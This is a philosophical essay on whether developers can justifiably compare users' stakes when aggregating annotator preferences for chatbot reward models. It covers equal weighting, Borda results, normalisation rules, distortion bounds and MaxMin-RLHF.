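A developer who can't test a pipeline can still ask what the available evidence supports. Suppose the developer wants to know which of two replies is better for ten users as a group. Seven prefer reply x and three prefer reply y, and the developer knows nothing else about them, not even roughly how much any of them cares.

An evidentialist could say that the developer should suspend judgement, as Feldman and Conee said we should about the number of ducks, because the total depends on how much each user gains or loses and nobody has evidence about that. Another evidentialist could point out that seven people gain from x and three from y, and that nothing suggests the three have more at stake. If we treat similar evidence the same way, each user counts equally and the evidence favours x.

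When one user's preference conflicts with another's, the two evidentialists agree, because equal weighting gives a tie. They disagree when one side has more people, as usually happens with hundreds of annotators.

### Ten students and two balls of string

Coakley defends equal weighting with an example about string. Ten students go into a room one at a time, and each cuts one piece from a ball of red string and one from a ball of blue. Each then reports which of their two pieces is longer. Seven say red and three say blue. Coakley thinks someone who knows only this is justified in believing that the red pieces together are longer than the blue ones.

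He relies on two principles. Unbiasedness requires us to treat information from every individual alike unless we have evidence, or some other positive reason, to treat it differently. Coherence requires our beliefs about a total to follow our beliefs about its parts, so learning that one more student has a longer red piece should make us more confident that red is longer overall.

The belief could still be false, because one of the three, Robert, might have cut more blue string than everyone else put together. Coakley replies that we have no evidence of this, and that Robert might equally have cut much less than the others.

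The evidence favours red even if we know that someone like Robert exists. Suppose one student's two pieces differ in length by more than all the other students' differences combined, but we don't know which student. That student's pieces alone determine which colour is longer overall. If each of the ten students is equally likely to be that student, there is a 70 per cent probability that red is longer, because seven of them have longer red pieces. Coakley says we can be more confident when 45 students out of 50 are on one side than when only 30 are. Under the same assumptions, the probabilities are 90 and 60 per cent.

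This reasoning fails if the people on one side tend to have more at stake. In the earlier example, 60 people each gained 1 unit from x and 40 each lost 3. A developer who knew only how many people were on each side would be justified, on Coakley's view, in believing that x was better, but that belief would be false. If most conflicts between users were like that, equal weighting would usually give false results, and a reliabilist would reject it. An evidentialist would reject it only if they found evidence of this pattern. Even weak evidence, such as a few interviews suggesting that people who prefer the gentle reply also feel things more intensely, would be a reason to stop treating the two sides alike.

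Equal weighting also suggests that y is better for Ann and Ben together. Ben's log-odds for y were twice Ann's for x, which could mean that he had more at stake or that he chose more consistently. Suppose that people vary as much in what they have at stake as in consistency, and that the two are unrelated. The natural guess is then to split the difference evenly, so that Ben is about 1.4 times as consistent as Ann and has about 1.4 times as much at stake. This split depends on the assumption about how people vary, because the choices fit every other split equally well.

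### From two principles to a formula

Coakley makes the argument precise with three axioms about an option's expected value, meaning the amount of overall good we should expect it to contain.

- Equal treatment: learning a given fact about one person changes an option's expected value by the same amount as learning that fact about anyone else.
- Pre-evidential indifference: before any evidence, all options have the same expected value.
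- Equal positive supervenience: learning that someone is better off with R than with another option raises R's expected value by a fixed amount h, which is greater than zero. Learning that they are worse off with R lowers it by h, and learning that they are equally well off leaves it unchanged.

Call it a win for R when one person is better off with R than with one other option, and a loss when that person is worse off. If every option starts at the same value E₀, then

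expected value of R = E₀ + h × (wins of R − losses of R)

The same formula holds for any other option B, with the same E₀ and h. We should therefore believe that R contains more overall good than B if and only if R's wins minus its losses exceed B's.

When everyone ranks all the options without ties, scoring options by wins minus losses gives the same order as the Borda score, which counts only wins. With m options, each person's ranking puts an option in m − 1 contests. If the option wins w of them, it loses the rest, so its wins minus losses equal 2w − (m − 1). Summed over everyone, this is twice the option's Borda score minus a number that is the same for every option, so both scores give the same order.

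Three of the five annotators from earlier rank the three answers x, y, z, and the other two rank them y, z, x.

| Answer | Each of the three | Each of the two | Total wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | −2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| y | 0 | 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| z | −2 | 0 | −6 + 0 = −6 |

On Coakley's rule, the developer should believe that y is best overall, although three of the five prefer x.

The argument relies on the fixed amount h more than Coakley's two principles seem to justify. Under those principles, a win must count in an option's favour, and count equally whoever it comes from, but a rise from last place to second need not be worth as much as a rise from second to first. Suppose everyone gains 1 unit by getting their favourite of the three instead of their least favourite. The total for x, measured from each person's worst answer, is 3. The total for y is 2 from the pair who like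 it best, plus whatever the other three get from their second choice. If y is halfway between z and x for each of them, y's total is 3.5 and it wins. If y is only a quarter of the way up, its total is 2.75 and x wins. The two options tie when y is a third of the way up, and the rankings don't show which side of that point the three annotators are on.

### An unplanned defence of reward models

In the idealised case described earlier, reward models already rank answers this way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the usual Bradley–Terry fit orders options by Borda count when choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the model, such as who made it. The result assumes that every pair of options is equally likely to be compared, that there is enough data to reveal how often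 people choose each option over every other, and that the model can give any option any score.

This is because, once the model has been fitted, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Of any two answers, the one with the higher score has a better chance of beating every third answer, and a better than even chance of beating the lower-scoring one. Its predicted total is therefore higher, so it must have won more contests.

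If Coakley is right, a developer who meets these conditions has a ranking that fits the evidence the labels provide, even though the Bradley–Terry model produces it by treating disagreement as noise around one shared quality. This is a much better defence than the designers gave. But a developer who has never thought of the argument holds a belief that, like that of Feldman and Conee's Alfred, is justified but not well-founded.

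Real datasets seldom meet these conditions. If Ann labels a thousand pairs and Ben labels a hundred, Ann has ten times the influence, but the developer has no evidence that she has ten times as much at stake. A developer who takes majority votes before fitting can no longer use this defence either, because majority voting ranks x above y for the five annotators.

Coakley's formula gives odd results when some answers appear in more contests than others. Suppose one answer wins 60 of 100 contests and another wins 9 of 10, against similar opponents. Their wins minus losses are 20 and 8, so the formula ranks the first answer higher, apparently just because annotators saw it more often. A Bradley–Terry fit would rank the second higher. Coakley could answer that Unbiasedness also covers how we select evidence, and that this selection was biased. That seems right, but the developer then has to correct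 the data before using the formula, and Coakley gives no rule for doing so.

Most companies have evidence beyond the rankings, such as whether a user gave up, complained or thanked the chatbot. Coakley says a belief isn't justified if it ignores relevant evidence like this, so the defence of weighing people equally works best for a developer who has only the rankings.

### Whether z should affect the choice between x and y

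As before, x takes the lead if the developer removes z, because x's wins minus losses are then 1 and y's are −1. This breaks Arrow's independence condition. Coakley argues that justified beliefs can't be subject to this condition, because anyone who followed it could end up with incoherent beliefs.

His proof has two cases. In the first, the developer starts with different degrees of confidence in two comparisons, say 60 per cent that x is better overall than y and 40 per cent that x is better overall than z. The developer then learns that y and z are equally good for every person. This means y and z must be equally good overall, so the developer should be equally confident in both comparisons. But under independence, facts about y and z are irrelevant to how either compares with x, so the figures stay at 60 and 40.

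In the second case, the developer starts with the same confidence levels for every pair of options: 45 per cent that the first is better, 45 per cent that the second is better, and 10 per cent that they are tied. The developer then learns that everyone is better off with y than with z. If x is at least as good as y overall, it must therefore be better than z. The developer is 55 per cent confident that x is at least as good as y, so should be at least 55 per cent confident that x is better than z. But Independence keeps the developer's confidence that x is better than z at 45 per cent.

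The same point holds for the five annotators when everyone's preferences are known. Three of the five prefer x to y, and the same three prefer x to z. A developer who followed independence and treated the options alike would be as confident that x beats y as that x beats z. But all five prefer y to z, so y is certainly better than z overall, and x might fall between the two, beating z but not y. The developer should therefore be more confident that x beats z than that it beats y.

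This is a convincing argument against independence as a rule for beliefs, but it doesn't show that y is better than x. A developer could coherently be 70 per cent confident that x beats z and 55 per cent confident that x beats y, and would still put x first.

Another of Coakley's examples helps explain why z might count in favour of y. Students write down several words, including their favourite author and the city where they were born, and then rank their own words by length. If many of a student's other words fall between the author and the city, the gap in length between those two is probably large. For three of the annotators, nothing falls between x and y, but for the other two, z does. If somebody had picked z at random from all the possible answers, this would be some evidence that x and y are further apart for those two annotators, because a random answer is more likely to fall in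 a wide gap than in a narrow one.

However, a different extra answer would favour x. Suppose the chatbot also writes w, which the three annotators rank between x and y and the other two rank last. Wins minus losses are now 7 for x and 3 for y. So x leads with two answers, y leads with three, and x leads again with four.

Coakley uses the term "unjustified domain fallacy" for trusting a result that depends on a badly chosen set of options, as in his example of the king and the peasant. He says we should choose the set according to our theory of what is good for people, and include any alternatives about which we can get distinct evidence. We know enough about poverty and farm work to improve the king's list, but a fair sample of chatbot answers is much harder to define. A developer usually has whatever the chatbot happened to write, which may include many versions of the same answer. If the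 chatbot writes three nearly identical versions of z instead of one, y's lead over x grows from 2 to 10.

The requirement of distinct evidence presumably excludes exact copies, but someone has to decide how different two answers must be to count separately. Until then, the five annotators' rankings don't support x over y or y over x. Suspending judgement seems right for such a close case. Lopsided results are harder to reverse. If 45 people prefer x and five prefer y, extra answers reverse the result only if x and y are, on average, more than nine times as many places apart in the rankings of the five as in those of the 45.

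### Equal weight as evidence and as morality

Coakley offers two grounds for Unbiasedness and thinks either is enough. One is methodological and draws on a 1955 article by Harsanyi, who put forward what Coakley calls the principle of unwarranted differentiation. According to this principle, if two objects or human beings behave similarly in every relevant way we can observe, it is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis" to assume some hidden difference between them. Coakley treats Unbiasedness as a generalisation of this principle and calls the approach broadly evidentialist.

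Coakley generalises quite a lot from Harsanyi's principle. The principle applies to people who behave alike, whereas the seven users who prefer x and the three who prefer y behave differently in the respect that matters. However, Coakley needs a weaker conclusion than Harsanyi did. He claims only that we have no reason to expect Robert's pieces of string to be longer or shorter than anyone else's, not that they are the same length.

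This makes it easier to answer Rossi's objection that a theory that is neutral about how people's feelings compare assumes less than one on which they are equal. We can have the same expectation for each person even if people differ greatly. But a neutral evidentialist can refuse to form any expectation. We might expect students to cut roughly similar amounts of string because we know something about students and string. Coakley recognises that background knowledge can affect our intuitions, and suggests imagining students in an unknown place who rank words in an unknown language. In that case, it is less obvious that we should expect everyone's differences to be about the same size. It still seems odd to be no more confident in one total than in the other when 45 out of 50 students are on the same side.

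Coakley's other ground for Unbiasedness is moral. Everyone deserves equal concern, so we shouldn't give one person's good less weight than another's without a reason. He says a sceptic who argues for bias has to refute both grounds.

However, a sceptic who suspends judgement isn't arguing for bias, and the moral ground for weighing people equally isn't evidence. A referee can treat two teams equally without believing that they want to win equally badly. Equal concern also doesn't imply that everyone's preferences should count the same. For example, a nurse who cares equally about two patients will treat the one in agony before the one with a mild headache. To apply the moral principle, the developer would need to know who has more at stake, and they don't.

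The moral ground is more relevant if the overall good is a construct, as Coakley suggests it may be, because equal concern could then be part of what "better overall" means. A developer who took this view would have to tell the public that the claim is partly moral.

People may find it hard to tell which ground they are relying on. Rossi suggests several explanations for why Adam and Eve agree on the clam chowder. They may assume their feelings are comparable because this leads to a decision they consider fair. They may be comparing how much it matters to satisfy each child's preference. Or they may be following a rule that needs no comparison between people, such as minimising the largest concession anyone has to make from their own best outcome. In each case, the children could sincerely believe they had compared how strongly they felt.

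### Centimetres and units of welfare

Treating all possible values of an unknown quantity as equally likely can give different results depending on how we describe the quantity. Coakley mentions a well-known example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about a factory that makes cubes with sides up to 2 centimetres long. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the probability that the next cube has sides of at most 1 centimetre is one half. But the faces can have an area of up to 4 square centimetres, so if we treat all areas as equally likely, the probability is a quarter. If we treat all volumes as equally likely, it is an eighth.

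Coakley replies that this problem arises when there are several parameters, while welfare is only one. But a single parameter can also raise the problem, because it can have rival descriptions. A cube's length, area and volume describe one quantity, since each fixes the other two. Similarly, we could measure welfare in Ann's units or in Ben's.

Suppose Ann gains one of her own units from x and Ben gains one of his own from y. On the evidence, Ben's unit is equally likely to be worth two of Ann's or half of one. Ben's expected gain in Ann's units is the average of 2 and 0.5, or 1.25, so y seems better. But Ann's expected gain in Ben's units is also 1.25, so x seems better. Treating the two possibilities alike therefore gives opposite results depending on whose units we use.

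This doesn't happen with string, because a centimetre is the same for every student. If we could also measure Ann's and Ben's gains in a third unit, we might say that one gains 1 and the other gains 2, with each equally likely to gain more. Each then has an expected gain of 1.5, so the result is a tie, as equal weighting requires. But a sceptic denies that any such unit exists.

Coakley challenges sceptics to say which principles should govern our beliefs about string, and why those principles don't apply to welfare when we have the same kind of rankings in both cases. He thinks it would be arbitrary to accept them for string and words but not for welfare. But the lack of a common unit for welfare seems to be a good reason to treat it differently, at least until someone shows that it has one.

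Coakley's reply depends on whether each desire has a strength of its own. If it does, there is a common unit, even if nobody can measure desires in it, and the comparison with string holds. If the only facts about desires are comparative, there are no amounts for us to have expectations about, so the comparison no longer supports equal weighting. Coakley then has to rely on his account of the overall good as a construct.

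Coakley has a better answer to people who object to particular results of equal weighting. Suppose one person readily risks death for small pleasures and another is extremely cautious. Equal weighting might imply that death is a lower level of welfare for the cautious person, and somebody may object that being dead must be the same for everyone. Coakley replies that the objector is already comparing different people's welfare. The objection succeeds only if that comparison is justified, in which case we should add it to the evidence, and scepticism about such comparisons has failed.

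### Davidson and Rossi on understanding other people

Another defence of the assumption that people are alike is that we couldn't understand anyone without it. Davidson (2004) takes this approach in *Problems of Rationality*, in an essay first published in 1986. Marcia Cavell's introduction explains that, on his view, anyone interpreting another person must to some degree fit that person's attitudes into their own scheme, including their own values. Interpreting what people say and do therefore already provides a basis for comparing them. Davidson doesn't expect this to decide hard cases, only to explain what it would mean for a comparison to be objective.

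Davidson argues that the comparisons are objective even though the interpreter relies on his or her own values. This reliance would make them merely subjective only if we had some other idea of what people's beliefs and desires are really like. Since we don't, the best interpretation is as objective as anything could be.

Philosophers call this a transcendental argument, which moves from something we undoubtedly do to what must be true for us to be able to do it. In Rossi's 2006 reconstruction, an interpreter has to assume three things about another person: that the person's desires vary in strength, as the interpreter's do; that similar causes generally produce similar beliefs and values in both of them; and that the person is broadly rational by the interpreter's standards.

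Rossi objects that none of this requires the strengths to be comparable between people, since we can make sense of what Adam and Eve each do without comparing the two children's feelings. The philosopher Ruth Weintraub made a similar objection in 1998. Gandjour reports her view that interpreting people makes us give everyone a utility scale with the same range, which isn't the same as finding out how intensely they feel.

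Rossi (2011), in *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepts that Davidson's original argument fails. One reason is an objection Barry Stroud raised in 1968 against ambitious transcendental arguments in general, that a belief can be false even if we can't think or interpret without it. Rossi therefore defends a "modest" version, which aims to show only that our beliefs about how people compare can be justified. Drawing partly on Gandjour's account of the paper, we can set out this version roughly as follows.

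1. We interpret other people's behaviour by attributing beliefs and preferences to them.
2. In doing so, we believe that they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances. Gandjour takes this to include preferences of the same strength.
3. This belief is part of what makes interpretation possible, so it fits together with everything else we believe about other people's minds.
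4. A belief can be justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs.
5. We can therefore be justified in believing that people are similar in this way, and in making comparisons that follow from it.

The fourth step is the coherentist view of justification, which Rossi says in his 2009 thesis that the argument needs. In the 2011 paper he asks for an "internal" account, on which, roughly, what justifies a belief has to be within the believer's own perspective. Feldman and Conee could accept the argument if they counted the rest of a person's beliefs as evidence. Goldman couldn't accept it as it stands. There could be two populations whose members interpret each other in the same way and with the same success, but in one, people in the same circumstances feel equally strongly, and in the other, some feel ten times as strongly as others. The modest argument gives both populations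 the same justification for comparing people, but only the first usually gets the comparisons right.

As Gandjour points out, Rossi appeals to what interpretation requires, whereas Harsanyi appealed to simplicity. Rossi's argument therefore doesn't depend on simplicity being a sign of truth. But his own earlier objection still applies to the second step. If we can explain Adam's behaviour without comparing his feelings with Eve's, it isn't clear why interpreting him should commit us to any belief about equal strength.

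Even if interpretation requires some similarity in strength, it can't require much. Rossi's reconstruction of Davidson allows differences between people as long as their behaviour remains intelligible. If Ben felt everything twice as strongly as Ann, we would have no trouble understanding him. The modest argument might therefore justify a developer in believing that one user's boredom matters less than another's poisoning. But it gives little support to a close comparison such as the original one between x and y, where a factor of two in Ben's k was enough to change the result.

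Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, proposes that a correct interpretation of a person must fit both their choices and how pleasant or unpleasant things feel to them. He imagines two people who rank everything the same way and so would make the same choices. One hates nearly everything and picks the least bad option, while the other is delighted by nearly everything and picks the best. An interpreter who only had to make sense of their choices could treat the two as equally content.

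His example isn't a problem for a developer who only adds up gains and losses, because the two people's utilities differ by a constant, so any change affects them by the same amount. But a developer who wants to protect whoever is worst off needs to tell the two people apart. Coakley's method of counting wins and losses can't do that, because it assigns the same numbers to any two people who rank the options the same way.

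## Common scales chosen by rule, and voting rules that avoid comparison

A developer with no reliable way to compare users, and no evidence about how they compare, could still choose a common scale, just as a country chooses which side of the road to drive on without drivers having to believe that side is correct. The developer could also use a voting rule that seems to need no scale. Either approach might give a reason to train the chatbot one way rather than another before anyone knows who gains more.

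### Two ways to fix a scale

List thinks evidence alone cannot settle comparisons between people, but he describes two ways of settling them that he considers non-arbitrary. One is to pick certain states and treat each as equally good for everyone. His examples are a bundle of goods that leaves a person deprived and one that leaves a person with as much as they could use. If we count the move from the first to the second as the same gain for everyone, we can use each person's choices between gambles to measure their other gains in a shared unit. If we also count each state as the same level for everyone, we can compare levels too. Even if we know only people's rankings, a single chosen state can still serve as a shared zero.

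For chatbot users, the two states might be getting no help and having the problem completely solved. Suppose Ann is indifferent between reply x and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a complete solution and a 10 per cent chance of no help. Her figure for reply y is 80 per cent. Ben's figures are 30 per cent for x and 70 per cent for y. On this scale, Ben gains 0.4 from getting y instead of x and Ann loses 0.1, so y is better overall by 0.3. But if a complete solution is worth five times as much to Ann as to Ben, her loss is 0.5 in his units, which is more than his gain, so x is better.

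List acknowledges that this assumption is normative. The developer could defend it by saying that everyone's problem deserves equal concern. That is a decent reason to use the scale, but it gives no reason to believe that Ann and Ben would be equally relieved.

List's other proposal is to assume that everyone expresses utility in the same way, for example through facial expressions or tone of voice. He describes three attitudes to this assumption. A realist thinks it is true, perhaps because utility corresponds to some physiological state. A pragmatist, like Harsanyi, adopts it as good scientific method unless observable evidence counts against it. A sceptic thinks science gives no reason to make any assumption about this. List compares the pragmatist's choice to taking another English speaker's "rabbit" to mean rabbit, although stranger translations would also fit the evidence.

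The assumption allows different comparisons depending on what the developer observes. If the developer measures how content people are with each reply, it can rank those levels of contentment but can't tell how large the gains are. To find the sizes of gains, it needs to measure how people react to a switch from one reply to another.

The realist's version is a factual claim, so it needs support. A developer who takes the pragmatist's view has adopted a convention, so they shouldn't present the results as a discovery about users unless simplicity is a sign of truth.

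### Worst option 0, best option 1

The best-known rule for putting people on a common scale is range normalisation, also called the zero-one rule. It scores each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1, and uses their choices between gambles to place the others in between. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that, for preferences over gambles, only normalising this way and then adding up the scores satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The method violates Arrow's original independence condition, and their abstract opens with a quoted argument that this is unavoidable, because we can tell whose preference between two options is stronger only by seeing how each person compares those options with others.

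The rule can give absurd results if the scale covers only the options on offer. Suppose one of two answers would slightly bore Ann and the other would poison Ben. Each has a worst and a best option, so Ann's boredom counts as much as Ben's poisoning.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman considered a version that avoids this result in his 1995 article *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. A post by Grilo (2026) with the same title includes a language model's summary of the article that Hausman called accurate. Hausman's scale runs from the worst to the best of everything a person has conceived of, so boredom would presumably take up a tiny part of Ann's scale and poisoning a large part of Ben's.

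Hausman examined the theory that people's welfare consists in the satisfaction of their preferences, meaning that the world is as they prefer it to be, whatever they feel about it. He argued that anyone who takes this theory literally must use the zero-one rule if people's utilities are cardinal and have upper and lower limits. If Ann and Ben are both at the bottom of their scales, neither has any preferences satisfied, so Ben's preferences can't be less satisfied than Ann's. Someone who thinks that Ben's bottom is lower must be comparing something else, such as how miserable each of them feels. The argument does not appeal to fairness.

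Yet Hausman did not think the rule gives the comparisons that morality needs. Suppose Ann and Ben lead very similar lives, but Ann can't imagine anything much better while Ben can imagine paradise. The rule might put Ann at 0.9 and Ben at 0.3, which would count Ben as much worse off just because he has a better imagination. Hausman concluded that we should stop identifying welfare with the satisfaction of preferences.

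In a critical note on Hausman's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub sets out his argument in three premises: the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences, the rule is unfair, and a theory of well-being is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons. She argues that Hausman fails to establish the first. She also thinks that the third, if correct, would undermine other plausible theories of what is good for people, which he may not have intended.

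A developer who accepted Hausman's first premise still couldn't apply the rule to labels. Ann's labels compare chatbot answers with one another, so they don't show whether the gap between two answers is a thousandth or a millionth of the distance between the worst and best things she can conceive of.

### Equal say

Normalisation can use other features of people's utilities. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, favour variance normalisation, which rescales everyone's utilities to have the same variance. Variance measures how widely a person's utilities spread around their average. The paper is mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the mathematical problem is the same. Its guiding idea is "equal say", roughly that no theory or person should get more influence than another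 just because of the scale.

Range normalisation uses only the two ends of each scale. It therefore favours anyone who puts every option near the top or the bottom over someone who puts most options in the middle. In the paper's example, Sophie has 1 per cent confidence in a theory that forbids all lying and 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation makes one lie as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives are on the second. The rule therefore forbids Sophie to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family.

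The two rules can also disagree about chatbot answers. Suppose a chatbot could give eight users one of four replies about a diagnosis, each either blunt or gentle, with or without sources. Three users want a blunt reply and care about nothing else. The other five want a gentle reply with sources, and care about both equally. The table gives their utilities on the zero-one scale, followed by the totals under each rule.

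| Reply | Each of the three | Each of the five | Total, equal ranges | Total, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, with sources | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 13.1 |
| Blunt, no sources | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Gentle, with sources | 0 | 1 | 5 | 14.1 |
| Gentle, no sources | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.1 |

To make the variances equal, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which is 0.5 for each of the three and about 0.354 for each of the five. The gap between the two replies with sources becomes 2 for each of the three and about 1.41 for each of the five. These gaps add up to 6 for the three and about 7.1 for the five, so the gentle reply wins. With equal ranges, the totals are 3 for the three and 2.5 for the five, so the blunt reply wins. Neither rule uses evidence about how much one user cares compared with another.

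An option that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose the chatbot also writes an insulting reply. The three rate it 0, like the gentle replies, while the five put it as far below their previous worst reply as that reply is below their best. The five's utilities are now much more spread out, so variance normalisation shrinks the gaps between their utilities for the other replies. The gap between the two replies with sources now totals about 6.1 for the three and 3.7 for the five, so the blunt reply wins under this rule too.

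Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would object to rescaling for each decision separately. They show that doing so can lead any method of this type to recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. They prefer to fix the scale once, over all the decisions someone might face, which also allows a decision to matter more to one person than to another. They admit this is harder to use. A developer would have to know how widely each user's preferences vary over everything that might happen to them, and how likely each possibility is.

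The paper separates three possible aims for such a scale. The scale might describe how utilities compare. It might deliberately reduce the influence of someone who really has much more at stake, because letting that person dominate would be unfair. Or it might help people reach an equitable agreement when there is no fact about how their utilities compare. Only the first aim would justify a belief about who gains more, and the three philosophers disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on it.

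Users who know the rule can also exploit it. Under range normalisation, the five users could get the gentle reply by claiming that the blunt reply with sources is as bad for them as their worst option. The blunt reply's total would fall from 5.5 to 3, while the gentle reply's would stay at 5. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked with the three philosophers, says that any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and isn't dictatorial is vulnerable to lying.

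### Axioms for reward models

Voting rules don't require measuring how widely each person's utilities vary. In a 2024 position paper, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. Every reward model already combines people's choices by some rule, so it makes sense to choose that rule deliberately.

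In the same year, Micha, Luise Ge, Daniel Halpern and four others published *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, which tests reward models against standard requirements for voting rules. They proved that the Bradley–Terry fit and a broad family of generalisations fail basic requirements, including the Pareto principle from Arrow's theorem. This is consistent with the Borda result, even though an answer everyone prefers to another always gets the higher Borda score. The Borda result assumes that the model can give each answer any score, whereas in the paper the score has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features.

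We can see how this goes wrong by scoring answers on detail and warmth. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators want as much detail as possible and 40 per cent want as little as possible. They all prefer the warmer of two equally detailed answers, but detail matters far more to them. The developer collects equally many labels on each pair of these answers:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 |
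| Q | 1 | 0 |
| R | 3 | 1 |

The 60 per cent rank them R, Q, P and the 40 per cent rank them P, Q, R, so every pair splits 60 to 40. The best fit gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of about −0.27. R has three more units of detail than P, and Q has only one more, yet both beat P by the same margin. The model fits this by counting R's warmth against it. If the chatbot later writes two equally detailed answers, the model will give the colder one the higher score, although every annotator would choose the warmer one.

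We don't need to compare anyone's gains to see that this is a bad result, because everybody loses.

The paper proposes linear social choice, in which a rule considers only the rankings that some weighted sum could produce and chooses among them by principles from voting theory. One of the paper's rules takes the answers that could come first and ranks highest the one that wins the most majority contests. It fills the remaining places in the same way and never overrides a unanimous preference. This rule would fix the problem with warmth, but because it counts majorities, it still can't respond to a minority with much more at stake.

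*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO, which trains the chatbot without a reward model, also follows the Borda order. In one example, half the users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, but DPO ranks it above the first only if the third answer is rare in the data. Raising the third answer's share from 2 to 4 per cent puts the first answer above the second.

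Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method can learn how answers rank by average utility from labels that don't identify annotators. Knowing who gave each label helps, but in their model everyone's choices depend on utility in the same way, so k is still the same for everyone.

### Distortion

Computer scientists use a quantity called distortion to measure how much total utility a method can lose by using only people's choices. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case consistent with those choices.

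Suppose 100 users choose between two answers, x and y, and each user's two utilities add up to 1. Fifty-one users prefer x, and majority voting selects it. In the worst case, those 51 are almost indifferent and get about 0.5 from either answer, while the other 49 get 0 from x and 1 from y. Total utility is then about 25.5 for x and 74.5 for y, so the distortion is about 2.9.

In 2025, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang applied this idea to chatbot training. They assumed that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with the same k. When k is large, their bounds are approximately as follows:

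- No method can guarantee a distortion below k/2, and one called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this.
- RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least k, even if the developer sets no penalty for drifting from the earlier chatbot.
- With such a penalty, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with k or have no limit, depending on which pairs annotators see.

Nash learning aims for a chatbot whose answers people prefer to those of any other chatbot at least half the time. If the preferences form a cycle, as in Arrow's example of disarmament, cold war and hot war, the chatbot gives each option a third of the time.

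The bounds get worse as k rises because the choices of very consistent annotators reveal less about how strong their preferences are. If an annotator almost always picks the answer they prefer, a small preference looks much like a large one. At k = 10, Nash learning guarantees about a fifth of the best achievable average, while the standard methods may reach a tenth or less.

These figures assume that users' utilities are on a common scale. If we multiply the utilities of the 51 users in the majority by ten, nobody's vote changes, but the totals become 255 for x and 304 for y, and the ratio falls from 2.9 to about 1.2. If we instead add 1 to everyone's utility for both answers, the ratio falls to about 1.4, so distortion also depends on where we put zero. If people's stakes could differ without limit, a single dissenter might outweigh all the other users, and the distortion would be unlimited.

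Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang's limits of 0 and 1 are less demanding than range normalisation because they don't require anyone to use the whole scale. But they do exclude the possibility that Ben gains a thousand times as much from one answer as Ann could gain from any. The bounds are useful to a developer who has independent reason to think that stakes vary only within limits. That developer could prefer Nash learning as the safer method without knowing who gains most, but couldn't use the bounds to show that stakes are limited in this way.

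### MaxMin-RLHF

Some developers may care more about protecting whichever group does worst than about the total. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting annotators into groups by their labels, fitting a separate reward model for each group, and training the chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest.

They argue that a single reward model must misrepresent some groups. They prove a minimum distance between its parameters and those that suit a given group. This minimum grows as the group's preferences differ more from the others', with larger groups weighted more heavily. In an illustration using film reviews, the majority cares almost only about positive sentiment and the minority almost only about brevity.

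To find the group with the lowest reward, the method has to compare reward levels between groups. Suppose the majority's reward model gives x a score of 2 and y a score of 0, while the minority's gives x a score of 1 and y a score of 2. The lowest score is 1 for x and 0 for y, so the method chooses x. If we add 3 to both of the majority's scores, they become 5 and 3, and the majority's model still predicts the same choices. But the lowest score is now 1 for x and 2 for y, so the method chooses y.

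Shirali and colleagues turn this into a general objection. They ask which ways of combining rewards give the same ranking no matter which reward functions we use, as long as those functions fit people's choices. They find that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant does this. This excludes MaxMin and Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together. MaxMin can still work if the developer sets a zero for each group, perhaps by using one of List's chosen states, but the labels don't supply that zero.

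Chakraborty and colleagues report that in their experiments the method improved win rates for minority groups by more than 33 per cent "without compromising the performance of majority groups". If one group gains and no group loses, the change is an improvement even if nobody can compare the groups' levels. In those experiments, at least, this is a better argument for the method than its egalitarian aim. But it applies to groups as a whole, and some members of a group may still have lost.

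### Whether voting rules avoid comparing people

One way around Arrow's theorem is to compare people's gains or levels of welfare. Another is to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives and use Borda scores or range normalisation, which can be done without assuming that welfare is comparable between people. Many social choice theorists therefore reject the old claim that social choice needs interpersonal comparisons.

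Baccelli (2023), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, agrees that they have refuted the claim on a narrow reading, but defends a broader version. He argues that some comparisons of welfare are possible even when we don't assume that welfare is comparable, and that comparisons of things other than welfare also matter. In his view, giving up independence amounts to allowing some of the comparisons that independence would exclude, so these two ways around Arrow's theorem are less different than they look.

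The Borda rule, for example, compares people by the number of places between two options, whereas range normalisation uses the share of each person's own scale that lies between them. Of the five annotators from earlier, three put x one place above y and two put y two places above x. The Borda rule counts 3 for x and 4 for y, so it gives each of the two twice as much weight on this pair as each of the three.

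Baccelli says he isn't arguing against independence on the grounds that we ought to be able to make such comparisons. His argument also doesn't turn a comparison of places into a comparison of gains. Anyone can count places correctly, so a developer can easily justify a belief about them. But to conclude that the two annotators gain more from y than the three gain from x, the developer needs to connect places with gains, as Coakley tries to do.

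### Fair procedures without a belief about welfare

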